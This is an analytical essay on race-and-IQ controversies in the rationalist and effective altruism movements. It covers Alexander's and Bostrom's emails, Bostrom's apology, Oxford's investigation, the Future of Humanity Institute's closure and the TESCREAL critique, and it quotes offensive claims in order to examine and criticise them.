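According to segyges, the only plausible meaning of the sentence in Alexander's email is that he thought Black Americans genetically less intelligent. That overstates the sentence, which contains two hedges. Still, the first link he offers in support leads to a long post about the Black-White gap in intelligence, so it would be hard to argue that he had some milder kind of biodiversity in mind. The email was also private and seven years old when Brennan published it, and his views may have changed in that time. But a commenter on Thorstad's essay about Alexander, which Gaensbauer (2024) shared on the EA Forum as *Human Biodiversity (Part 4)*, says that Alexander gave "moderate probability"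 to some HBD views in a more recent, public review of a book by the political writer Richard Hanania. If so, he has held roughly the same partial belief for years.

Other items in the case against him are weaker. Thorstad notes that Alexander once said he would make Murray "welfare czar". The remark comes from a list in which Alexander imagined waking up as Donald Trump on inauguration day, with the socialist Bernie Sanders as labour secretary and Bitcoin's unknown inventor running the Treasury. Readers disagreed about how much he was joking, but a welfare post fits his agreement with Murray about basic income and has no obvious connection with race. On LessWrong, a reader of *Human Biodiversity (Part 4)* objected that Thorstad had listed everything bad about the neoreactionaries as though Alexander endorsed it, when Alexander had dismissed most of it as garbage in the email.

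### Harris and Murray

Sam Harris, a writer and podcaster, belongs to the movements' wider audience more than to their core, although he has interviewed Yudkowsky, Bostrom and MacAskill. In April 2017 he had Murray on his podcast and presented him as the victim of an unfair campaign. Harden and two other psychologists, Eric Turkheimer and Richard Nisbett, responded in Vox. They accepted that IQ tests measure something real and that scores are heritable within groups, but denied that this was any reason to think the racial gap is genetic, and they criticised Harris for not challenging Murray's claims. Critics accused them of choosing evidence selectively, and one of Nisbett's co-authors answered that charge in Genetics and Human Agency's *The science and ethics of group differences in intelligence*.

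Sam Harris and Vox's Ezra Klein debated claims about race and IQ in 2018. Harris said he was concerned about how people treat those who discuss uncomfortable data, and that he had no particular interest in racial differences. Klein replied that nobody can discuss such claims sensibly without addressing what Americans have used them to justify.

Judging by that exchange, Harris was defending Murray's right to speak. But a host also makes a guest's claims more believable when he presents the guest as a truth-teller under attack and doesn't raise the main scientific objection. Harris could have defended that right just as well with Harden or Turkheimer also on the show.

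### Manifest

Manifest is an annual forecasting conference at Lighthaven, a Berkeley campus that the LessWrong team runs. Many rationalists and effective altruists attend, but it is not an official event of either movement.

Thorstad has listed the speakers he objects to. In 2023 the organisers invited Hanania, but changed his talk to a book signing after protests. In 2024 they invited him back as a special guest, along with Jonathan Anomaly, now of Herasight. Razib Khan, Stephen Hsu and Brian Chau also spoke, and the neoreactionary writer Curtis Yarvin gave an unofficial party afterwards. *The Guardian* reported on the guest list that June, and a public row followed.

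JSc (2024), an effective altruist, wrote in *EA should unequivocally condemn race science* of having become ashamed to admit being one at parties. JSc's main example was Hanania, who had written under a pseudonym against interracial marriage and suggested that Black people could not govern themselves. Hanania publicly disowned those writings in August 2023, after a journalist exposed them. He also had a professional reason to attend the conference, since its founders had started Manifold, a prediction market on which his think tank had run a forecasting tournament.

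JSc's post drew 26 comments and a score of only 7. A movement eager to condemn race science would presumably have scored it higher, though some voters may have disliked the argument rather than the conclusion.

The later programmes are better evidence of tolerance than the 2024 one. An organiser can invite one controversial speaker by accident or for some unrelated reason, but by 2025 these organisers knew what people objected to. According to Thorstad's list, Hanania, Hsu and the pseudonymous blogger Cremieux spoke that year, and Khan, Hsu and Cremieux spoke in 2026. The list shows that the organisers still invited people at the centre of this dispute, but it covers only one conference and does not show what any speaker said on stage or that all of them hold the same views on race.

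### What reader surveys can show

Critics often cite a survey of Slate Star Codex readers as evidence that such views are common among rationalists. It asked readers what they thought of human biodiversity, which it described as the belief that races differ genetically in socially relevant ways. One effective altruist objected that anybody could agree with this wording because cystic fibrosis and sickle-cell disease are more common in some groups. Another replied that the question obviously wasn't about cystic fibrosis. The second is probably right about how most readers understood the question, but its wording doesn't mention intelligence, so a favourable answer doesn't show what a reader believed about IQ.

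The sampling is a bigger problem, because readers chose whether to answer. If 8,000 did and 30% of them favoured HBD, the usual margin of error would be about one percentage point, but a large sample doesn't correct for who chose to answer. If readers who favour HBD were twice as likely as others to fill in the survey, their true share of the readership would be 18%, and if they were half as likely, it would be 46%.

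Many readers also belong to neither movement. Such a survey can show that a substantial number of the blog's readers are open to HBD, but not what effective altruists or AI safety researchers believe. There seems to be no representative survey of either group on this question. Impressions are unreliable because people hide unpopular opinions. In the 2014 email, for example, the writer says he voted down a LessWrong comment about political bias in universities that he thought "correct and important", because he didn't want it on the site.

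### Open inquiry and its costs

The best argument for letting people discuss HBD is that punishing dissenters would weaken the evidence against it for anyone who cannot check the science personally. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that genes do or do not contribute to the gap. If scientists who can speak freely would report "no contribution" 90% of the time when that is true and 10% of the time when it is false, their report should make the reader 90% confident that genes do not contribute. If dissent ends careers, scientists might instead report "no contribution" 95% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false. The same report should then leave the reader only 61% confident.

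Something similar had happened to the LessWrong commenter. A *Harvard Crimson* article proposed that universities stop research that justifies oppression, and the commenter responded by trusting academics less whenever their conclusions matched their own politics.

Defenders of open discussion add that equal moral worth does not depend on test scores, so egalitarians have nothing to fear from the answer. In their view, people who treat equality as something a genetic study could refute endanger it needlessly. In *A grand anticlimax*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2021) accepts that some people who learn to think for themselves will "think bad things", but judges the benefit worth the risk. Many of Alexander's defenders seem to reason similarly. One forum commenter says they think his views are wrong but honestly reached, and don't believe anyone should be condemned for following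 the evidence as well as they can.

The argument about trust is a good reason not to sack researchers or ban books. It is weaker for anyone willing to read the science, who can assess Lewontin's seed example and the Dutch test scores without relying on anyone's authority.

The strongest objection to "just asking" is that it does harm, and seldom to the people who enjoy asking. A Black forecaster who comes to Berkeley to talk about prediction markets may have to spend the weekend among people debating whether Black people are less intelligent, while white attendees can find the debate stimulating and go home. Beliefs about race and IQ can also affect decisions. Bird and colleagues quote the psychologist Heiner Rindermann, who finds it "rational and ethically acceptable" to judge job candidates partly by group when good information about the individual is missing. That is alarming in a movement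 where some leaders once drafted a scoring system for members that included IQ.

If Black members leave, the discussion also loses some of the people most likely to spot a bad assumption about Black lives, such as that two families are comparable once you control for the parents' education. An event that welcomes every opinion can therefore have a narrower debate than one that turns a few speakers away.

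Attention also makes a claim seem more credible than its evidence warrants. Lala, Brown and colleagues observe in *Impediments to countering racist pseudoscience* that much of the public still thinks of races as genetically distinct, though almost all academics who study race do not. A respected blogger who calls the question open therefore reinforces what many readers already suspect. Greenspan (2022), in *Genes, Heritability, 'Race', and Intelligence*, sees no compelling scientific reason to put much effort into measuring average differences between groups with such blurred boundaries. The gunman who killed ten Black people in Buffalo in 2022 cited both hereditarian psychologists and mainstream geneticists in his manifesto. Misuse alone therefore cannot determine which research should stop, but it is a reason to demand good evidence before promoting a claim.

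Bird and colleagues distinguish free speech, which protects bad arguments, from academic freedom, which depends on scholars holding one another to high standards. A conference is closer to the second, because it has a limited number of places and a speaker who doesn't get one can still publish, blog and argue. Open inquiry is a good reason for organisers not to campaign for anyone's dismissal, but not a reason to make someone a special guest. If they think the genetics of group differences belongs at a forecasting conference, they could invite a population geneticist to explain it.

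## Nick Bostrom's 1996 email and what followed in 2023

In 1996, Nick Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student in London, sent a mailing list an email that has become the most notorious statement about race and intelligence from anyone in these movements. Few people knew of it until he published it with an apology in January 2023. By then he was a famous Oxford philosopher and the director of the Future of Humanity Institute, so people treated the email as evidence about effective altruism and longtermism as well as about him.

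### The Extropians list

The Extropians were transhumanists who organised in the early 1990s. Members of their unmoderated mailing list discussed science fiction, future technology and much else. Bostrom was not the only member to post a racist message. Truthdig quotes another who wished for "the separation of the white and black races". Some members objected to each message.

Bostrom wrote the email in a thread about offensive ways of communicating. *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, an article in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, gives most of the email's text. He wrote that he had always liked "the uncompromisingly objective way of thinking and speaking", and that the more repugnant a statement was, the more it appealed to him, provided it was logically correct. He gave the example "Blacks are more stupid than whites", and wrote that he liked the sentence and thought it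 was true.

He explained that he meant black people probably had a lower average IQ than mankind in general, based on what he had read, though he might be wrong about the facts. He denied disliking black people or thinking it fair to treat them badly. But he wrote that most people would hear the sentence as an expression of hatred, which he spelled out with a racial slur. He thought it laudable to accustom people to "the offensiveness of truth", but warned that speaking like this outside the list might be less effective and could do the speaker "some personal damage".

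The example fails Bostrom's own test of logical correctness. Most people would read the sentence as a claim about black people generally, and a difference between averages doesn't support that. *The Bell Curve* reported an average gap of 15 IQ points in the United States. With a gap that size, a random member of the lower-scoring group outscores a random member of the other about 24% of the time. His explanation also compares black people with mankind, while the sentence compares them with white people.

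The email does not mention genes, so Torres goes beyond the text in describing the belief that Black people are less intelligent for genetic reasons as "exactly the view that Bostrom expressed in his email". Still, readers in 1996, two years after *The Bell Curve* appeared, may well have assumed that Bostrom meant a genetic difference.

### Discovery and publication

Torres found the email in 2022 while preparing articles on longtermism and eugenics, and wrote to everyone in the thread to ask whether it was genuine. One confirmed that it was. Torres also asked Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's colleague at the institute, who thought it was probably authentic and then, apparently, warned Bostrom. Bostrom dated his apology 9 January 2023. He does not use Twitter, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, so Sandberg posted it there for him within two days.

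Sandberg defended Bostrom, writing that the email did not represent the man he had known for 25 years and that it had become "significantly more offensive in the current cultural context". People who had been students in the 1990s replied that it would have been just as shocking then. Bostrom's own behaviour supports them, because he predicted in the email that people would think him a racist, and he says he apologised within 24 hours.

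The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing ‘Disgusting’ N-Word Mass Email* pointed out that Bostrom had left the slur uncensored and had not explicitly apologised for the claim about IQ. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* linked the email to his 2002 remarks on dysgenics. Timnit Gebru considered the apology and Sandberg's thread worse than the email because the two men had written them "in preparation for publicity".

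### What Bostrom took back

Bostrom begins *Apology for an Old Email* with his reasons for writing it. He had heard that somebody was searching the list's archives, feared "smear campaigns" and wanted to "get ahead of this". He thought it would probably have been best if everything on the list had stayed "buried and forgotten".

He then writes "I completely repudiate this disgusting email", calls the slur repulsive and says that the message "does not accurately represent my views, then or now". But he never says which views he means. He might never have believed in the IQ gap, or might have believed in it and regretted only the contemptuous wording. He wrote in 1996 that he thought the sentence was true, so readers could reasonably expect him to say whether he really thought so at the time.

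In a section on his actual views, Bostrom writes that unequal access to education, nutrients and basic healthcare is "deeply unfair" and sometimes leads to differences in "skills and cognitive capacity". He lists charities to which he has given many thousands of pounds, including GiveDirectly, the Black Health Alliance and the Iodine Global Network. The last of these fits his argument because iodine deficiency during pregnancy can damage a child's brain.

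The donations are good evidence that he wants to reduce these inequalities but weak evidence about what he believes causes them, because people can think a group inferior and still send it money. Torres once heard a Swedish professor argue that white people would give to the global South only if they accepted that people there were genetically less intelligent and could not help it.

Bostrom says that the question of genetic causes is outside his expertise, that he has no "particular interest in the question", and that he would leave it to people with more relevant knowledge. His lack of interest may be genuine, since his work on embryo selection concerns differences between siblings. His claim to lack expertise is less convincing, because he has published on the genetics of cognitive ability and could have read the literature more easily than most people. He could have written that he was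 no expert but knew of no good evidence for a genetic cause, which would have left the question open and removed much of the suspicion.

He also says that he does not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", and mentions the atrocities committed in its name. He adds that bioethicists sometimes use the word more broadly, to include parents' access to genetic screening during IVF. He favours "wide parental choice" there, including some enhancements. Both positions match what he has published. But the email hadn't mentioned eugenics, and many readers wondered why he had cited his papers on human enhancement in an apology for a racist message. Torres's explanation is that the articles in preparation were about longtermism and eugenics.

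### Whether it was a good apology

Torres thinks people who apologise should show that they understand why what they did was wrong, show sincere remorse, and take concrete steps to put things right. Bostrom does worst on understanding. He calls the email idiotic and offensive but doesn't discuss the people it insulted or why claims like the one he made in it frighten them. He does little better on concrete steps, since he lists past donations and promises nothing new.

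His remorse is harder to judge. Torres doubts it because so much of the apology is about Bostrom protecting himself, and because Bostrom then wrote on his website that the world sometimes seems to distract us by buzzing around our ears "like a swarm of bloodthirsty mosquitos". Torres takes the mosquitos to be Bostrom's critics. The timing makes that plausible, though Bostrom named nobody. In his favour, if he did apologise in 1996, he did so long before he had a reputation to protect.

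The passage on genetics, which angered people most, is the strongest evidence that Bostrom was being honest. Flatly denying that genes play any role would have saved him a great deal of trouble, and someone who cared only about public relations would probably have done so. A Black effective altruist from Nigeria, living in Britain, wrote on the EA Forum that the affair had slightly raised their opinion of Bostrom for this reason. They thought it would have been tragic if he had professed a more acceptable view that he did not hold.

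This defence concedes part of the critics' case. If the passage is honest, Bostrom did consider a genetic cause possible in 2023, and his sincerity gives people who find that possibility insulting no reason to feel better. But the passage does not support Torres's stronger conclusion that he still believes white people are more intelligent, because he declined to answer the question.

### Responses at Oxford

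Black students at Oxford had more immediate worries. Deborah Ogunnoiki, a third-year classics student who also studied philosophy, told Cherwell she was terrified that someone "who could've taught me" would casually suggest that her race made her less intelligent. She felt the philosophy department was protecting Bostrom more than its black students. Joyce Ekakoro, who was studying philosophy, politics and economics, said that arriving as a member of a minority was difficult enough, and that the email left her "upset and uneasy". She hoped the university would act.

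The university opened an investigation and, before it ended, condemned Bostrom's views "in the strongest terms possible". On 13 January the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, published its own statement. It said it was committed to academic free speech and did not moderate its members' opinions, but rejected both the views and the "abhorrent language". Its chair repeated this in an email to all philosophy students and told them where to find support.

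### The dispute over equal counting

On 12 January the Centre for Effective Altruism posted a single paragraph on the EA Forum. The Centre said that effective altruism is based on "the core belief that all people count equally", and condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words". The post received 155 comments.

Many commenters disliked the tone, which they thought suited a press office better than a community. Several complained that the centre had not mentioned the email's age, and one accused it of "publicly knifing a long-term colleague". Others welcomed the statement. A GiveDirectly donor from outside the movement wrote that, given Bostrom's standing, they would have taken silence as consent.

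Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, objected to the claim about equality itself. He wrote that in almost ten years in the community, he could not remember hearing anyone seriously argue that all people count equally. He pointed out that effective altruists often measure benefits in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health, and that this method usually favours the young over the old. They also discuss whether beings that can feel more happiness or suffering matter more, and whether AI systems might matter at all.

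Habryka also argued from evolution. Most people give an ape less moral weight than a human, and no sharp line separates humans from their ape-like ancestors. He therefore thought it would be surprising if genetic differences among people alive today had no effect at all on their moral weight, though he expected any effect to be very small. He preferred to defend equality by arguing that people are "basically worth the same" because their minds differ so little.

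The replies distinguished between people and their interests. One commenter took "people count equally" to mean that no one's wellbeing is more important than anyone else's. A British nationalist who prefers a small benefit for Britons to a large one for foreigners breaks that rule, but a doctor who treats the sicker of two patients does not. Another commenter observed that equality is always equality in some particular respect. Giving a beggar and a billionaire $100 each treats them equally in money, but the beggar benefits far more. Philosophers such as Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer ask us to give equal weight to equal interests, which does not require believing that people have equal abilities.

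Habryka's QALY example is compatible with that principle. Suppose a treatment would give a 20-year-old 60 more healthy years and a 70-year-old 12 more. Treating the younger patient produces five times as many QALYs, even though each healthy year counts the same for both patients.

### One healthy year at two IQs

The principle is easier to test when two people would benefit equally. Suppose a clinic has one dose of a medicine that would give either of two patients one more healthy year. Anna has an IQ of 85 and Ben has an IQ of 130. Each would gain one QALY, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer Ben.

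Someone who thought that cleverer people were worth more might multiply each year by the patient's IQ, but ratios between IQ scores mean nothing because IQ has no true zero. On the current scale, Ben's year would be worth 1.53 times as much as Anna's. If psychologists had set the average at 500 instead of 100 and kept the same spread, Anna would score 485, Ben would score 530, and his year would be worth only 1.09 times as much.

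Habryka's argument suggests a less arbitrary reason to favour Ben, which is that his mind might let him gain more wellbeing from a year of life. If he gained 5% more, giving equal weight to equal wellbeing would favour him by 5%. But anyone who believes this needs evidence about how much Anna and Ben enjoy or suffer, which an IQ score doesn't measure.

Ben's usefulness to other people could also count. Suppose he is a medical researcher, and an extra year of his work would give strangers half a healthy year in total. Treating him would then produce 1.5 QALYs, while treating Anna would produce one. An impartial clinic that considered nothing else would choose Ben, because the strangers' interests count too. But if Anna is a nurse whose work would give her patients 0.8 of a healthy year, treating her would produce 1.8 QALYs, and the clinic should choose her. The clinic needs to know what each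 of them does for others, and IQ is a poor guide to that.

So the principle rules out the idea that clever people's lives are worth more, but it doesn't stop a movement from favouring clever people as more useful, as the PELTIV draft did.

The principle also does not rule out Bostrom's 1996 claim. Habryka thought the centre's reassurance fell flat partly because being impartial about where people live has little to do with racism. The GiveDirectly donor, who welcomed the statement, similarly argued that someone can believe black people are less intelligent and still send aid to Africa.

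The Centre for Effective Altruism later accepted some of the criticism. It explained that staff had drafted the paragraph as a quotation for journalists and that posting it on the forum had been a mistake. It said the sentence about equality was meant to reassure people who might conclude from Bostrom's email that the movement was racist, and not to imply that Bostrom disagreed with the sentence. The centre confirmed that it had meant equal weight for people's wellbeing, and edited its introduction to effective altruism to make this clearer. It also began describing the movement's principles as "core hypotheses", open to revision. That description was probably accurate, but it may not have comforted a black reader who wanted to know whether the movement regarded them as an equal.

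### Calls to step down, and a pledge

Readers gave 231 points to a critical response by Habiba Banu, an effective altruist, according to the EA Forum's *Bostrom apology* page. Banu thought that Bostrom had been defensive and had ignored the history of ideas like his. The votes are a rough guide at best, because moderators warned that new accounts were joining to vote on the subject and that the results might not represent the forum's usual readers.

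An anonymous post arguing that Bostrom should step down as director scored 97 and drew 94 comments. Its author wanted him to stay at Oxford as a researcher and complained mainly about his management, which had already damaged relations with the university. The author thought the apology had also strained the institute's relations with staff, funders and partner organisations, and said Bostrom seemed to have published it without having anyone check it. Defenders replied that he was the main reason for the institute's success, and that a research institute should be judged by its ideas rather than its administration. Both sides may have been right, because the author proposed removing him only from his administrative job.

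On 9 February some organisers of local EA groups published a short pledge, *EA Community Builders’ Commitment to Anti-Racism & Anti-Sexism* (Rockwell, 2023). They condemned racism and sexism, "including “scientific” justifications for either", and said that these had no place in effective altruism.

Duncan Sabien, a forum member who agreed that racism and sexism are harmful, opposed the pledge because it committed nobody to anything. He feared that people would treat anyone who declined to sign as a bigot, and that an empty pledge would make a useful one harder to organise. He suggested a promise that others could check, such as spending 2% of a group's budget on outreach to an under-represented group for five years, though he later became less keen on that example. His comment scored 142, compared with 27 for the pledge.

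The organisers answered that they had dropped a more specific draft because they wanted to publish quickly and many groups lacked the money to fulfil it. They also said that members of their groups could no longer tell where the movement stood. Chris Gatewood, an African American effective altruist, was relieved to see the pledge. He did not want the movement to shun Bostrom or everyone who believed in human biodiversity, but he thought waiting for a perfect statement would have been a mistake.

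Sabien's criticism is fair as a judgement of the text, which required no action. But a signatory from EA Italy reported some practical results. The group was about to publish a code of conduct and was setting up an anonymous complaints form, though it would probably have done both a few weeks later anyway.

### Oxford's finding

The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated him. According to Ough, he could not contact his colleagues or do any work for the institute, and when staff asked the university about the institute's future, it told them this was a matter for the director.

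On 10 August 2023 the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him "to be a racist", that he did not hold racist views, and that his apology was sincere. It also said it was encouraged that he had begun a "journey of deep and meaningful reflection", which included some self-education. He returned to work and added the university's statements to his apology.

The investigators presumably heard from Bostrom at length, so their finding deserves more weight than guesses based on two pages of text. The mention of self-education also suggests that after January he did more to meet Torres's demand for concrete steps than he had promised in the apology. But the lines he published contain no reasons and leave open what he thinks about genetic causes.

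### Why the institute closed

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, eight months after the university cleared Bostrom. *The Guardian* focused on race and eugenics, and Anthony (2024) wrote there, in *‘Eugenics on steroids’*, of the institute's "toxic and contested legacy". Cherwell's headline, *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, used the same phrase. It comes from Torres, who used it in Truthdig to describe longtermism, not the institute. Readers of either headline could easily have concluded that Oxford closed the institute because of the email.

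The faculty stopped the institute from hiring and raising money in 2020, more than two years before the email became public. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) describes "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". The institute had reached around 40 staff before the pandemic. In 2018 it had received £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy, a grant funded by the largest donation in the faculty's history at the time, but it never spent a large part of the money because it could not hire. Its biggest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape the restrictions.

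The institute's staff were partly to blame. Sandberg admits that they did not invest enough in university politics and made "serious missteps" in communicating with the rest of Oxford. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up the institute's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, which Ough saw, he wrote that Bostrom put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. Someone passed the letter to the faculty, and Bostrom thinks this set the institute back by about a year. By June 2022 the number of staff had fallen to its 2017 level.

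The email therefore cannot have caused the freeze or the departures. The decision that ended the institute came in late 2023, when the faculty chose not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, a few months after an investigation that had kept the director away from his work. Senior staff had been looking for ways to save the institute, such as hiring a chief executive, joining one of the colleges or moving to the Faculty of Physics. Those plans needed allies in the university, and having a director under investigation for racism would have made allies harder to find.

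Bostrom told Ough that he had asked the university whether the email had anything to do with the closure, and that it said no and told him it lacked the capacity to manage the institute. Ough notes that Oxford has not contradicted this account. Oxford's public statements give no reason for the closure. The university told Ough that it regularly considers "the best structures" for its research, and told Cherwell that the decision had been difficult and the institute's contribution important. Both sides have reason to prefer the administrative explanation. Closing an institute over its director's opinions would raise awkward questions for Oxford about academic freedom, and Bostrom is unlikely to want his email to be the cause.

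Others have suggested different causes. The Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity* speculates that Sam Bankman-Fried's disgrace affected Oxford's attitude. A passage in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* compares the institute to a fish that outgrew its hole and upset the neighbours.

The Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford institute with close ties to effective altruism, belonged to the same faculty and remained open when Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute closed. If Oxford had mainly wanted to distance itself from Bankman-Fried or from longtermism, it would have had much the same reason to close both. This suggests that the cause was particular to Bostrom's institute, but the comparison doesn't show how much its bad relationship with the faculty or Bostrom's notorious email contributed.

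Most likely, the institute was already failing by 2022 and the affair made a rescue harder. How much harder depends on what faculty members said to one another when they discussed the contracts in late 2023. Chris Timpson became the faculty's chair in 2018, and staff say relations grew worse under him. He declined an interview with Ough.

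## The TESCREAL argument that these movements descend from eugenics

Bostrom's email is also a small part of a historical argument that Torres makes with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI systems. Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models (she says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned), and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the effort to build AGI are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century".

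### Seven movements, one acronym

Gebru had wanted to write about eugenics and AGI. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public discussion, she recalls that she and Torres could hardly mention anyone without listing the other movements and institutes the person belonged to. They coined the acronym TESCREAL to save space. The dates below come mostly from Globaia, a science-communication group that has condensed the paper for general readers.

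| Movement | Central idea | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome human limits | 1957 (the word), late 1980s (the movement) |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, helped by free markets | 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | AI that improves itself will soon surpass people and transform the world | 1991 |
| Cosmism, in its modern form | Posthuman minds should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | 2010 |
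| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do the most good they can | 2011 |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics | 2017 (the word) |

Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle. Jaiswal's (2025) summary, which shares the paper's title, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, lists four things that Gebru and Torres think the movements share: ancestry and members, a belief that technology will bring either paradise or apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes, and great influence in the technology industry. Their evidence comes from the writings of leading figures, journalists' investigations of who funds whom, and histories of eugenics.

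### First-wave and second-wave eugenics

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. First-wave eugenicists, from Galton until about the 1970s, tried to control who had children, so any improvement would have taken many generations. Second-wave eugenicists want to improve people directly, within a single generation, through genetic engineering and other new technology. Torres thinks the main difference between the waves is method. In this account, modern transhumanism combines the second wave's methods with an ambition that some first-wave eugenicists already had. If breeding could produce the best possible humans, those eugenicists saw no reason not to go on and create something better than humans.

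Torres says that transhumanism is "uncontroversially" a version of eugenics, namely the liberal kind, but this is true of only part of it. Choosing or editing embryos is eugenics under the wide definition, but memory drugs, brain implants and longer lives are not, because they don't change inherited traits. A computer program has no inherited traits, so calling AGI a eugenic project uses the word more broadly than even the broadest of the usual definitions allows. Gebru and Torres can still say that the ambition to create superior beings is the same, but that is a claim of resemblance, which needs its own defence.

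### The argument in five premises

1. Transhumanism came from eugenicists such as the biologist Julian Huxley.
2. The other six movements share people, institutions and ideas with transhumanism.
3. People in these movements keep the discriminatory attitudes of the first eugenicists.
4. These movements explain why companies are racing to build AGI.
5. The race harms marginalised people.

Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should stop trying to build AGI and work instead on "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols".

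### What Julian Huxley believed

Huxley, born in 1887, was the grandson of Thomas Henry Huxley, the zoologist known as Darwin's bulldog. He later became the first director of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Genetic Literacy Project's *Revisiting first UNESCO director Julian Huxley’s embrace of eugenics* suggests that he got his interest in eugenics from his Oxford tutor, Geoffrey Smith, and his friend Alexander Carr-Saunders, who wrote books on the subject. According to Bernhardt-Radu's *The eugenicist of UNESCO* (2024), Huxley thought eugenics was the key to a more evolved and harmonious world.

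Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, in which he wrote that the human species could, if it wished, "transcend itself". Globaia dates his development of the idea to his presidency of the British Eugenics Society, from 1959 to 1962, which began two years after the essay. This error does little to weaken the link between transhumanism and eugenics, because Huxley had already supported eugenics for decades. In 1946 he wrote that a radical eugenic policy was politically impossible for the time being but that UNESCO should see that people examined the question carefully.

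His views on race changed. In 1924, after a visit to the United States, he wrote magazine articles that treated Black people as mentally different from white people by nature. By 1935 he was a prominent critic of Nazi race theory. In *We Europeans*, which he wrote with the anthropologist Alfred Haddon, he argued that the word "race" was so misleading when applied to human populations that scientists should say "ethnic group" instead. In a lecture to the Eugenics Society the following year, he said that nobody could tell how far social classes differed genetically until their environments were more equal. Lewontin later made a similar point with his two plots of corn. Huxley remained a eugenicist, however, and still wanted to improve the inherited quality of the population.

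The premise about transhumanism's origin is therefore largely true. In his 2005 history of transhumanism, Bostrom himself credited Huxley with the word. But the modern movement began about thirty years after Huxley's essay, and using the same word does not show that the movement's founders took their reasons from him. Max More, who co-founded the Extropy Institute, defined "extropy" as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. This definition gives intelligence a prominent place, as a eugenicist would have, but it has nothing to do with breeding.

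Huxley is also an unlikely source for the racist claims in the 1996 emails. He spent part of his later career arguing against such claims, and they could have come instead from *The Bell Curve*, then a recent bestseller.

### When ancestry is evidence

The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* accuses Torres of the *genetic fallacy*, which is judging a belief true or false by its origin ("genetic" here has nothing to do with genes). The post argues that if a movement inherits guilt from anyone who influenced it, then a person with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather must be a eugenicist too. It also asks whether John Rawls's support for eugenics discredits all his ideas, including his theory of justice.

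Statistics is a better parallel, because its founders' work was closely connected to their eugenics. Galton developed the idea of correlation while studying heredity. Karl Pearson, who gave correlation its standard formula, held a chair of eugenics at University College London, and Ronald Fisher, who invented much of the modern theory of experiments, succeeded him. Yet researchers now use statistics to expose racial bias, and few people think Pearson's opinions make their results less reliable, since anyone can check the mathematics without trusting him.

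In 1925 Pearson and Margaret Moul published a study of Jewish immigrant children in London, which they used to argue against letting more Jewish immigrants into Britain. Pearson's belief in eugenics is no reason to doubt the correlation formula, but it is a good reason to look closely at his choice of subject, which children he compared and what he left out.

The origins of a belief matter more when people keep it without finding new reasons for it. Transhumanists have plenty of reasons of their own for wanting to cure diseases or live longer, and most people would share them without having heard of Huxley. Their emphasis on intelligence is more open to suspicion. Gebru and Torres trace the "obsession with IQ" to first-wave eugenicists, although Alfred Binet designed the first practical intelligence test in 1905 to find French schoolchildren who needed extra help, and American eugenicists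 then put the tests to other uses. Modern admirers of IQ who cite evidence that it predicts school grades have a reason of their own for valuing it, but those who think a high IQ qualifies a person to lead a movement probably have no such evidence.

First-wave eugenicists warned of a coming disaster, said that society needed more intelligent people to avert it, and proposed to change who was born. Vesoulis's article in *Unnatural Selection* describes technologists and investors who now support genetic optimisation of embryos as a way to meet the threat from AI. They leave the choice to parents, which is a large difference, but they also argue that civilisation is under threat and needs more intelligent people to protect it. This similarity is stronger evidence of continuity than Huxley's essay, though it applies to people who promote enhancement and not to someone who tests whether an AI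 system will help to make a weapon.

Torres left longtermism partly because of reading about utopian movements that became violent, many of which combined a vision of paradise with the belief that good ends justify any means. This is a real warning, whatever longtermism's origins. But to judge how serious it is, we would also have to count the movements that had both features and stayed peaceful. The nineteenth-century utilitarians, for example, judged actions by their results and hoped to transform society, and they mostly campaigned for better laws.

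The theologian Oliver Dürr also makes a comparison that does not depend on who influenced whom. In Seen and Unseen, he writes that Galton looked at the human species and its gene pool from a great height, and that this view conflicts with the dignity and rights of each person. Torres finds the same distance in Bostrom's remark that the worst disasters of the past are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", though Bostrom begins that sentence by acknowledging that such events are tragic for the people affected. A health ministry also has to consider millions of people at once. This view becomes dangerous when someone is willing to sacrifice individuals for the sake of the whole, and critics need separate evidence of that willingness.

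Arguments from intellectual ancestry are easy to make about almost anyone. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the EA Forum, traces Gebru and Torres's own complaints about utopias to theological debates of the early and mid-twentieth century. Even if that history is correct, it doesn't show that their complaints are wrong.

### Whether the seven belong together

Gebru and Torres are right that the movements have leaders in common. Bostrom fits the acronym well. He is a transhumanist, took part in the Extropian movement, has written about a coming superintelligence, and helped to found longtermism. His institute also shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Yudkowsky was another active Extropian in the 1990s, before LessWrong and MIRI existed.

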